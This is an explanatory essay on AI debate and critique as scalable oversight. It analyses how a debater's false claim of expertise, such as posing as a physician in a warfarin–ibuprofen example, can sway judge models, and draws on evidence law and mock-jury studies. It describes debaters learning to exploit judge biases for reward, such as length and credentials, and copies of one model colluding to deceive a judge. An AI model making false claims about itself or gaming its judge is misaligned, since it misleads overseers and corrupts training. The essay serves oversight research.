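# How claimed expertise sways AI judges in debate and critique, and which courtroom safeguards carry over

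## AI debate, critique and the comparison with courts

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. For example, two systems might debate whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely take ibuprofen for a sore back. One correctly answers no, because ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hampers the platelets, which raises the risk of serious bleeding even if the patient's clotting tests look normal. The other answers yes, and opens with "Speaking as a board-certified physician, I prescribe this combination routinely." This claim is false, since a language model has no medical licence and no patients, but an AI judge that sees only the two short texts cannot check either debater's credentials.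 If it sides with the self-described physician, it gets a medical question wrong because of a statement about the speaker.

Courts face much the same difficulty when a lay jury hears an expert witness. They have developed rules of evidence to address it, and psychologists have spent decades using mock trials to test how jurors react to experts. Designers of debate protocols could borrow from both the rules and the research, provided that courts and AI debate are alike in the relevant ways.

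### Debate, consultancy and critique

Debate is one method of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work the overseer cannot reliably check unaided. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call Google DeepMind's version "amplified oversight" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so they plan to have AI do part of the supervising.

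*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge, where one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs only one flaw and can steer the debate towards it until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. In an idealised version, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can make only quick (polynomial-time) checks, optimal play correctly answers any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

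The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, committed to an answer and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could pick misleading pixels, but they could not fake any or say anything about themselves. In a debate in ordinary language, a debater can make up evidence and claim expertise, for example by saying it is a physician.

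Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can only ask questions. The judges in the study answered hard reading-comprehension questions about stories they had not read, while the experts had the full text and could reveal short quotations from it. Human judges got 84% right after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with a human expert. Just over half the errors in human consultancy came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 played the expert, the study found no difference between the two protocols. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in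 a consultancy.

In critique, one system proposes an answer and a critic responds to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree, and the judge then decides whether the proposed answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the consultant defends an answer it produced itself, which makes for a fairer comparison than forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse.

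The verdicts in all of these protocols can serve as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a judge model votes eight times on each exchange. The system that proposed the answer receives a reward equal to its fraction of the votes, *r*, and its critic receives 1 − *r*. Suppose the warfarin debate were scored this way, and the votes split four to four without the physician sentence and six to two for the wrong side with it. The sentence would raise the wrong side's reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so the next version of the model would claim to be a physician more often. Consultancy carries the same risk more plainly, because Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people's ratings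 of single answers shape the model.

A judge does more harm by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues note that the first error reinforces flawed reasoning in the model, whereas the second only withholds a reward. Undue deference, a change in the verdict larger than the credential's value as evidence warrants, can cause either error, but in the physician example it leads the judge to endorse a wrong answer.

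The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate to an efficient market, which gives consumers what they will pay for even where they are mistaken about what they want. Skilled debaters likewise give the judge whatever persuades it, and will exploit any gap between what is persuasive and what is true. This can happen without anyone intending it. Early on, Kenton and colleagues found that their judge model favoured longer critiques. Their critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem until they capped the length.

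The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the argument a developer might one day make that a system trained through debate is safe. One of its assumptions is that human input, or a simulation of it, rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions at issue. A judge that defers to titles would break that assumption on questions where titles sound relevant.

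### Three forms of credential cue

A credential cue is anything other than the argument itself that signals expertise. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) lists credentials, institutional affiliation and cited sources, all of which can make a claim more credible regardless of its content. Sorting these cues by where they appear in the text helps protocol designers, because position determines how hard a cue is to remove.

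A label, such as "Board-certified physician", states outright who is speaking or who vouches for the answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached words such as "Expert" and "Unknown" to two competing answers, and swapping the labels alone shifted the verdicts of judge models. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the label is a separate line after a multiple-choice question, in which someone at one of four levels of expertise endorses an option. A simple filter could delete labels like these.

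A cited authority is harder to deal with, because debaters often should cite sources. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes debates in which the debaters are expected to back factual claims with evidence, and links to scientific papers count. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for biasing devices in news stories, distinguishes authority that substitutes for evidence from authority that accompanies it. In its bad example, a "leading nutrition expert" warns that a new formula could be devastating for children. In its good example, the same expert reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people, from a study she led, which gives readers something to check. In the warfarin debate, "leading cardiologists consider this safe" uses authority as a substitute for evidence.

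A debater can also write in an expert style without naming any expert. For example, a debater might write that "the pharmacokinetic interaction is clinically negligible" when they could say that the two drugs barely affect each other's levels in the blood. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines pro-jargon bias as taking specialised or professional-sounding language for a sign of rigour or expertise even when it adds no information. Because style runs through every sentence and some technical terms are useful, removing it requires rewriting the argument.

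### Who corresponds to whom

Despite its name, a judge model does the job of a jury, deciding what is true based on the evidence. In a jury trial, the judge rules on questions of law, including which evidence the jury may hear. Most debate protocols have no one in that role.

| In a jury trial | In a debate or critique protocol |
|---|---|
| Jury | Judge model, or a human judge |
| Trial judge | Usually nobody; a screener, if the designer adds one |
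| Lawyer for one side | Debater |
| Expert witness for that side | The same debater |
| Opposing lawyer and expert | Opposing debater or critic |

In the middle of the table, a debater does two jobs that are separate in court. A lawyer argues, and another person, with a name, a career and a duty to tell the truth, gives the expert evidence. The physician in the warfarin debate is an advocate vouching for itself, which a trial lawyer may not do. A consultant resembles a lawyer at a hearing where the other side is absent.

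Debate protocols do have rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the theoretical work in the field as designing rules that constrain the debaters and tell the human judge how to evaluate their arguments. Michael and colleagues' software marked genuine quotations from the story so that judges could rely on them, and Kenton and colleagues reduced a critic's reward for exceeding the word limit. These rules govern length, turns and verbatim quotation, so none of them would have kept the physician sentence from the judge.

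### The proposal to borrow from evidence law

*AI safety via debate*, the 2018 paper that proposed debate, observes that in legal argument experts explain technical matters to judges and juries with no background in them, and that knowing when this reaches the truth would help in designing debates. It also stresses that, unlike in court, both agents choose what to argue for and may even argue for the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. Many later experiments removed that choice. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater a side, which brings their debates closer to a trial than the original proposal was. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* later asked for help from outside machine learning, mainly from psychology and the other social sciences, and named law among the neighbouring fields.

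Cullen O'Keefe, now Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI, compared AI debate with court proceedings in a July 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He chose courts over parliaments and election campaigns because court proceedings restrict what the two sides may do far more tightly and aim more seriously at the truth. American evidence law admits anything relevant by default, then makes exceptions, many of which exist because jurors reason imperfectly. O'Keefe suggested that these exceptions could serve as a list of argument types likely to mislead a judge. They could also become part of the debate protocol, either by training debaters not to use such arguments or by adding a mediator, in the trial judge's role that the table above shows as missing, to screen them out before the final judge sees anything.

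O'Keefe also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter asked why anyone should think these rules had evolved towards truth. The commenter suggested that they might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, which have a complicated relation to truth. The commenter added that the people who changed the rules might have been wrong about which kinds of evidence lead to wrong decisions.

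The reply in the thread deals well with the law's purposes. Truth is the stated aim of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the low bar for relevance fits that aim. The legal system mostly pursues its other goals outside evidence law. Statutes of limitations bring disputes to an end, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the innocent, though it lets some of the guilty go. Some evidence rules do work against truth, such as the privilege that keeps a client's talks with a lawyer confidential, but courts read them narrowly for that reason.

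That does not answer the commenter's other worry. A rule meant to help jurors find the truth can still rest on a mistaken theory of how they think, and centuries of use would not necessarily expose the mistake, because courts seldom learn whether a verdict was correct. The rules are therefore best treated as hypotheses about what misleads a fact-finder (whoever decides what is true on the evidence, whether a juror, a human judge of a debate or a judge model). Mock-jury experiments have tested some of them on people, but the results may not hold for judge models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the judge models tested showed no comparable gain.

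### Where the comparison breaks down

Opposing experts in a trial are different people. One may have thirty years in the specialty and the other three, so credentials can help the jury judge which of them knows more. Debaters are often copies of one model. Kenton and colleagues train a single model to play both proposer and critic, Carro and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, and the 2018 paper recommends identical weights as an easy way to keep the debaters evenly matched. Between copies, "I am a physician" is no evidence of which side is better informed, so the judge should give it no extra weight, which makes the designer's task much simpler. This no longer holds if the two sides have different tools or access to different documents, but the protocol can then report that difference directly. The drawback of using copies is that they probably share blind spots, which separately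 trained experts are less likely to do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also warns that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

A court also cannot hold the same trial twice, once with the credential and once without. A debate's designer can. Liu and colleagues generated four plain debates about detective stories, then made 64 more from them by rewriting one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four manipulative styles, jargon among them, and leaving the other side's words untouched. Each of their 369 human participants judged a single debate, since nobody can unread a story. Judgments moved towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Their formula halves the difference between the two placements of the style:

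Δ = ½ [P(A wins | style on A) − P(A wins | style on B)]

The verdict shift was therefore about 17 points. This is the change in how often a side wins when a cue moves from one side to the other and nothing else changes. The effect of jargon alone was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so the 17-point figure describes manipulations chosen because they seemed likely to work.

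Those six models each judged every debate with no memory of its other versions, which no juror could do, and they could have kept going. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from judge models. If 507 verdicts were split evenly between two versions of a debate, chance alone would leave a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way on the difference. With 75,000 independent verdicts, the margin would fall below 1 point. The actual gain is smaller because the study used only 200 distinct debates, and repeating one debate adds little information about how the judge would treat another. An auditor who wants the smaller margin has to vary the questions as well as repeat them. A designer can still measure how a particular judge model responds to the word "physician" before relying on any of its verdicts, which no court has been able to do with a jury.

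A trial lawyer faces a given jury once and has to guess what will impress it, whereas a model being trained to debate faces the same frozen judge many times and receives a score each time. If the judge has a weakness for credentials, the model is likely to find it.

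## How much a credential should count

A judge model that ignored every sign of expertise would not be swayed by the physician sentence in the warfarin debate, but it would also discard useful evidence. An objection from a critic that has caught nearly every error for months deserves more weight than one from a critic that has been guessing. Designers need to work out how much a credential should influence the judge before they can say it had too much influence.

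### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(credential | side is right) / P(credential | side is wrong)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often sides that are right have the credential than sides that are wrong. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2/3, or 67%. The table gives four cases in which the arguments have left the judge at even odds, and all its rates are illustrative.

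| What the judge learns about one side | Rate if right | Rate if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds a verified credential | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| It claims a title that both sides claim equally often | 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% |
| It claims a title that wrong sides claim more often | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 38% |
| A critic that is right 80% of the time endorses it | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

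When debaters on the wrong side claim credentials more often than those on the right side, perhaps because debaters with weak arguments rely on them, a judge should treat the claim as evidence against whoever makes it.

The critic in the table correctly judges 80% of true answers and 80% of false ones. Overall accuracy alone wouldn't show how much its agreement should count. If 80% of the answers are correct, a critic that agrees with everything is also right 80% of the time, but its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

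The judge also has to weigh a credential against its own confidence in the answer. Suppose the judge is 90% confident, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the 80% critic objects. The objection divides those odds by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, so the judge should still accept the answer.

The figures in the table assume that the judge learns about only one side. In a debate it usually learns about both, and a missing credential is also evidence. If the right and wrong sides hold the verified credential independently of each other, only the right side has it in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of debates, and only the wrong side has it in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. When just one side has it, the ratio is therefore 42/12 = 3.5, and that side is 78% likely to be right. If both sides have it, or neither does, the ratio is 1.

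Many protocols ask the judge only for a winner, which makes undue deference harder to identify. If a judge has nothing else to go on, the most accurate policy is always to pick the side that is 67% likely to be right, rather than picking it two times in three. When the ratio is above 1, a large shift in verdicts can therefore be correct, and an auditor would need the judge's stated probabilities to tell whether the judge had overreacted. When the ratio is exactly 1, the credential carries no information and any shift towards it is undue, which makes the protocol much easier to audit.

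### Claimed and verified credentials

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers both an expert witness's qualifications and the reliability of the methods behind the opinion. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that if the other side challenges either, the side offering the witness must show that the testimony more likely than not satisfies the rule. In the warfarin debate, by contrast, the debater claimed expertise in one typed sentence, and nobody checked the claim.

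False claims make a claimed credential weaker evidence. If half of those without the credential that 60% of right sides and 30% of wrong sides hold claim it anyway, 80% of right sides and 65% of wrong sides will claim it. The ratio then drops from 2 to about 1.2, and the probability that a side claiming it is right drops from 67% to 55%. If everyone without the credential claims it, the ratio is 1 and the claim is no evidence either way. If only wrong sides lie, the claim becomes evidence against the speaker once more than 43% of the wrong sides without the credential claim it.

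A designer can still verify some things about a debater, such as which documents and tools it had and how often it has been right on questions with known answers. The protocol should report these facts in a field that debaters cannot write to. Otherwise, the judge cannot tell a genuine record from one a debater made up.

### Sides assigned at random

Suppose a protocol flips a coin to decide which debater defends which answer. Let *T* be any fixed trait of a debater, such as extra medical training or a title in its instructions. The coin ignores *T*, so

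P(*T* | defends the right answer) = P(*T* | defends the wrong answer) = P(*T*)

and the likelihood ratio is 1. Copies of one model can still differ in what they claim during the debate. If the model claims to be a physician equally often on either side, the claim has a ratio of 1 as well. If it does so more often when defending a wrong answer, the ratio is below 1. The ratio could exceed 1 only if the model claimed titles more readily when it was right, and even then the claim would reflect a habit of the model and say nothing about medical expertise.

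Even genuine expertise is uninformative when a coin flip assigns the answers. Suppose the protocol has verified that one debater is a much stronger model. That model is as likely to be defending the wrong answer as the right one, so its strength is no reason to believe it. If anything, the judge should allow for its greater ability to make a wrong answer look good.

An expert witness's support counts for more because the expert could have declined to give it, although lawyers weaken that evidence by seeking out experts who agree with them. Debaters who choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, can likewise decline to defend an answer, so a verified credential could have a ratio above 1 and count in favor of its holder's answer. Designers who assign sides at random lose that evidence, but they gain the simple rule that the judge should give credentials no weight.

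### What a credential adds to a checked argument

Credentials matter less as the judge checks more of the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by testing randomly chosen requirements. Suppose there are ten requirements, a bad schedule violates just one, and the organiser starts from even odds that the schedule is good. If the organiser checks five requirements at random, a bad schedule passes half the time and a good one always does. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the verified credential in the table, and the organiser does not have to trust whoever drew up the schedule. If that person also holds the credential, the two ratios multiply to 4, and the organiser can be 80% confident in the schedule. A schedule that passes all ten checks has no conflicts, whoever made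 it, so the credential adds nothing.

Real judges make mistakes when they check, and an argument about drug interactions does not divide into ten simple lookups. So a credential still has some value for steps the judge could not check or may have misjudged, but the judge should not count it twice. If physicians are right more often only because they give better arguments, a judge that has already credited an argument's quality should add nothing for the title.

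### Educating the fact-finder or having it defer

Learned Hand, later a federal judge, pointed out in 1901 that juries need expert witnesses because they cannot judge technical matters themselves, which also makes it hard for them to decide between two experts who disagree.

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller distinguish between educating a jury, so that it can reason about the expert's question for itself, and having it defer to the expert's conclusion. They favour education because they think a verdict should rest on the fact-finder's own understanding of the evidence. In *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems* (2015), Allen adds that the law's treatment of experts also reflects concerns beyond the theory of knowledge, such as how to organise trials and enforce rules. Most of those concerns do not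 apply to a debate protocol, so its designer can choose between education and deference mainly by which makes the judge more accurate.

A debate educates a judge weaker than the debaters by narrowing the dispute to steps the judge can check, as the 2018 proposal intended. This doesn't work for every judge, since most of the judge models that Carro and colleagues tested did not learn from debates as people did. A judge model that cannot learn from the debate has to guess or defer, and it will do better by deferring to a source with a good measured record than to whichever debater sounds more expert.

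In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng doubts that non-expert judges and juries can be taught enough to decide scientific questions themselves. Cheng proposes that courts ask whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. A judge model could likewise check pharmacology references on taking ibuprofen with warfarin. That would settle the warfarin debate, but it helps less with questions at the edge of current knowledge, where oversight is most needed and there may be no consensus to look up.

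Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes strong from weak deference and argues that only the weak kind suits courts and other settings where people must be able to publicly justify relying on experts. Under strong deference, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for believing something. A judge who updates by a likelihood ratio defers less, because the judge weighs the credential with the other evidence and a good enough argument can outweigh it.

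### Brewer's coin toss

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer asks whether a non-expert can ever choose between experts with good reason. His *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) considers four methods and finds all of them wanting:

- Non-experts lack the training to second-guess the science directly.
- They can look for general failures of logic, such as self-contradiction, but will spot only the obvious ones.
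- An expert's confident manner has no particular connection with being right.
- Credentials raise the question of who decides which ones count, and opposing experts often have equally good ones.

Brewer concludes that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with about equal credentials will on average do no better than a coin toss. He considers such verdicts illegitimate even when they are correct, because they are arbitrary. He proposes giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

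Giving the judge the debaters' expertise isn't an option in scalable oversight, because such a judge would have little need of the debate. Two copies of one model also have equal credentials, and the one assigned the wrong answer isn't arguing sincerely. If Brewer is right, the judge's accuracy in choosing between them should be close to chance.

Evidence from debates between people suggests that Brewer is too pessimistic about non-experts. The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues knew much less than the debaters, but they had verified quotations to rely on and did far better than chance. A non-expert can therefore do better than chance when the experts' arguments involve something the non-expert can check. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, which responds to Brewer among others, argues that no single criterion can justify a non-expert's choice in every case. Designers should therefore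 expect a judge's reliability to vary with the kind of question.

In training, a biased judge does more harm than an arbitrary one, though Brewer worries most about arbitrary verdicts. If the judge picks winners at random, both sides earn the same reward on average and the debaters learn nothing. If it relies on titles or a confident manner, the debaters learn to supply them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

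*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two broad ways to choose between conflicting experts, either by assessing the issue yourself or by assessing how reliable the experts are. Philosophers have mostly favored the second, because a novice cannot match the advantage that training gives experts on the issue. AI debate relies mainly on having the judge assess the issue.

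In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) argues that a novice can sometimes have good reason to choose one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can use arguments without fully understanding them. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more and so is more likely to be right. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. When the debaters are copies of one model, a judge can't infer that one knows more, because both know the same things. The judge can still infer that the copy that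 did better probably had the easier answer to defend. That is a reason to believe its answer only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which is the assumption debate rests on.

Evidence about a source's interests is often the easiest to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable report is weak evidence if its source almost never publishes unfavourable ones. A debater with an assigned side is the extreme case. It endorses its answer whether or not the answer is right, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only its arguments can count as evidence.

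Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts certify those who have mastered what they themselves consider fundamental. He then shows that agreement can be worthless. If expert *Y* is just as likely to follow expert *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right, *Y*'s support adds nothing to *X*'s. Their combined likelihood ratio is

*X*'s ratio × P(*Y* agrees | *X* is right) / P(*Y* agrees | *X* is wrong)

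For example, let *X* be the 80% critic, with a ratio of 4. If *Y* is a copy that always agrees with *X*, the combined ratio stays at 4. If *Y* agrees 90% of the time when *X* is right and 60% when *X* is wrong, its agreement raises the ratio to 6, and a judge starting from even odds should be 86% confident. Agreement from an equally accurate critic whose errors were independent of *X*'s would raise the ratio to 16 and the judge's confidence to 94%.

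Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that followers' opinions are not always redundant and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication in the proof is ordinary probability theory, so the practical question is how often followers are unable to detect their leader's mistakes. Followers who chose their leader carefully may add some evidence, but a second copy of the same critic has made no such choice. Designers should therefore measure how often the copies make the same errors before treating their agreement as extra support.

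Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice may be unable to judge an expert's answer when it is given, but some answers become easy to check later. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can recognise that astronomer's expertise.

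Goldman notes that jurors cannot investigate witnesses' records, but a protocol designer can test a critic on as many questions with known answers as are available. More questions give a more precise estimate of the critic's accuracy. If the critic gets 16 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval), which corresponds to likelihood ratios from 1.4 to 11. With 320 out of 400, the likelihood ratios narrow to between about 3 and 5.

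The judge's own accuracy also matters, because in experiments critics have helped only when they were more accurate than the judge. The designer has to repeat the test whenever further training changes the critic. The method's main weakness is that the test questions need known answers, and a larger sample does not fix this. A critic that is right on 80% of those questions may do much worse on questions whose answers nobody can check yet.

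## When credentials sway jurors

People may give a credential more or less weight than it deserves under Bayes' rule. Psychologists have studied how much weight jurors give credentials, mostly by having volunteers act as mock jurors, who read, hear or watch a simulated trial and then return a verdict. The experiments suggest that credentials matter most when jurors can't follow the testimony, though the most direct test of this was small.

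### The PCB trial

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 people from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a civil trial. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on workplace exposure to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of toxic industrial chemicals. The company conceded the exposure, so the jurors had to decide only whether PCBs had caused the cancer. Two scientists, one for each side, gave all the evidence on that question.

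The researchers made four versions of the video, changing only the testimony of the plaintiff's expert. In two versions, he had strong credentials, with degrees from prestigious universities, a teaching post at a similar one, a journal editorship and 45 published articles on cancer. In the other two, his credentials were modest. He had degrees from obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published far less. At each level, he spoke plainly in one version and in jargon in the other, so that "liver disease" became "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical testimony conveyed the same information. The match was not perfect, since only the plain sample answer in the paper mentions liver disease in humans.

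The defence expert always had strong credentials and spoke in jargon. Nobody cross-examined either scientist, and the jurors gave individual verdicts without discussing the case.

| Plaintiff's expert | Strong credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony: verdicts for the plaintiff | 91% | 64% |
| Plain testimony: verdicts for the plaintiff | 64% | 83% |
| Complex testimony: average estimate that PCBs caused the illness | 96% | 49% |
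| Plain testimony: average estimate that PCBs caused the illness | 53% | 70% |

Strong credentials raised the plaintiff's share of verdicts by 27 percentage points when the testimony was complex. They lowered it by 19 points when the testimony was plain, though that difference was not statistically significant.

Four groups of 12 to 16 people are too small to establish much. The 91% and 64% for complex testimony correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report p = 0.001 for this difference, but the test they name, Fisher's exact test, gives about 0.18 on these counts. If credentials made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five. The counts are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for the better-qualified expert to an advantage of more than 50 percentage points. An experiment would need about 37 jurors in each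 group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 27-point gap.

The main prediction, that the effect of credentials would differ between complex and plain testimony, has better support. The verdict counts support it at about p = 0.04, though the paper reports less than 0.01. Jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs were to blame support it more strongly. However, the researchers assigned 19 whole viewing sessions, rather than individual jurors, to a version, which weakens the evidence if people who watched together reacted alike.

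Even a well-established effect of this kind would not prove that jurors defer too much to credentials. The plaintiff's expert had either the same level of credentials as the defence expert or a lower one, and a juror who can't follow either scientist has some reason to prefer the better-qualified one.

The effect of jargon is harder to defend. Jurors put the probability that PCBs were to blame at 96% when the expert with strong credentials used jargon, but at 53% when he gave the same evidence plainly. The expert with modest credentials did somewhat better when he spoke plainly. Jargon may help only debaters who also claim strong credentials, which would fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that jargon on its own had no significant effect in their debates about detective stories.

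### Two routes to persuasion

Cooper and colleagues took their prediction from a theory that two groups of psychologists developed separately by the 1980s. In *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*, Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016) explain that, under this theory, a message can persuade people by either of two routes. People on the central route weigh the message's content, while those on the peripheral route rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or likability, or the number of arguments. People take the central route only if they are both motivated to think about the content and able to understand it.

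Cooper and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment on motivation by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. Participants heard a proposal to introduce comprehensive exams for final-year students and were told it came from either a Carnegie commission on higher education or a local high-school class. Participants with no personal stake were much more receptive when they thought it came from the commission, while those with a stake responded to the quality of the arguments regardless of the source. Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors want to reach a fair verdict, so they expected complex testimony to affect jurors' ability to evaluate it rather than their motivation to do so.

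Their data do not directly confirm that step. People in a pilot test found the complex testimony harder to understand. But on a ten-question true-or-false test after the trial, jurors averaged 7.3 correct answers, with no difference between the group that heard jargon and the group that heard plain speech. Either the test was too easy to detect a difference, or something other than poor understanding made credentials matter.

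The theory predicts that a debater's title can decide the verdict when the judge model is weaker than the debaters and can't follow their arguments. Suppose one debater's argument for the right answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 when fully understood, and the judge gives the opponent's title a ratio of 2. If the judge starts from even odds and follows the argument, it ends at 9 to 2, or 82% confidence in the right answer. If it can't follow the argument at all, only the title counts, and its confidence falls to 33% even though it gives the title the same weight as before. According to the two-route theory, people who can't follow the content also give the cue more weight. If the judge did the same and gave the title a ratio of 4, its confidence would fall to 20%.

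A title should therefore matter more as the gap between debaters and judge widens, and debaters can widen it themselves. In the PCB trial, the researchers decided how complex the testimony would be, but a debater defending a wrong answer can both claim a title and write arguments the judge can't follow. Its opponent has an incentive to restate the disputed step simply enough for the judge to check.

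Motivation is harder to apply to AI judges. A judge model doesn't get bored during a long trial, but its reasoning for each verdict may be limited. Cooper and colleagues cite evidence that people under time pressure rely more on shortcuts, and a tight reasoning limit might affect a judge model in a similar way.

Researchers also disagree about whether people use one route at a time. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) note in *Individual versus group decision making* that one version of the theory treats the routes as alternatives, while the other allows people to weigh content and use cues at the same time. If judge models do both, a title could still influence one that examines the arguments closely.

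### Highly paid experts

Strong credentials can also count against an expert. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments on how jurors react to an expert's fee, credentials and record of testifying. The first varied the credentials and the fee. Vierling's *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom* reports that jurors accepted the plaintiff's case in every condition except when an expert with strong credentials received a very large fee. The jurors found that expert annoying and did not believe him.

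In the second experiment, every expert had strong credentials, and jurors disliked and disbelieved the one who charged a lot and testified often. In the third, jurors held high pay and frequent testifying against the expert when his testimony was complex, but not when they could easily follow it. This is the same pattern as in the PCB trial, with different cues, but the third experiment did not retest whether credentials themselves matter more when testimony is complex.

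These jurors treated the fee as evidence of the expert's interests, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. They apparently thought a distinguished, expensive witness's opinion was for sale. AI debaters also have an incentive to win during training, but they have no reason to mention it, and "Speaking as a board-certified physician" suggests a disinterested professional. Designers should not expect a judge to distrust a title unless something in the exchange points to the debater's incentive.

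### Whether jurors notice flawed research

Valez and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that jurors are not very good at noticing when the research behind an expert's conclusions was badly done, though a juror might notice this without being able to assess the conclusions themselves.

In southern California, for example, researchers gave 223 people eligible for jury service a written summary of a child abuse trial. An expert for the defence described his own study of how suggestive questions affect children's memories of a medical check-up. Some jurors read about a sound study. For others, the researchers introduced one of three flaws:

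- The study had no control group, because every child answered suggestive questions and nobody answered neutral ones for comparison.
- It had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The neutral questions covered only central details of the check-up, and the suggestive ones only peripheral details.
- The interviewer knew what results the expert expected and could have influenced the children's answers.

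Jurors rated only the study without a control group lower than the sound one, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts. Of the jurors who read about the confounded study, 86% correctly recalled that only one group of children answered questions about peripheral details, and 90% of those who read about the informed interviewer recalled what that person knew. But they apparently did not see why these details mattered.

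The two-route theory suggests that jurors who miss a flaw will fall back on a cue. To test this, the researchers told half the jurors that a prestigious peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Publication did not improve their ratings of the evidence. Its only effect was that, when the study had no control group, jurors thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if a journal had published it. Other experiments on publication have had mixed results. Jurors who can't evaluate the content therefore don't rely on every mark of authority, and a designer can't assume that a judge model's reaction to one cue will predict its reaction to another.

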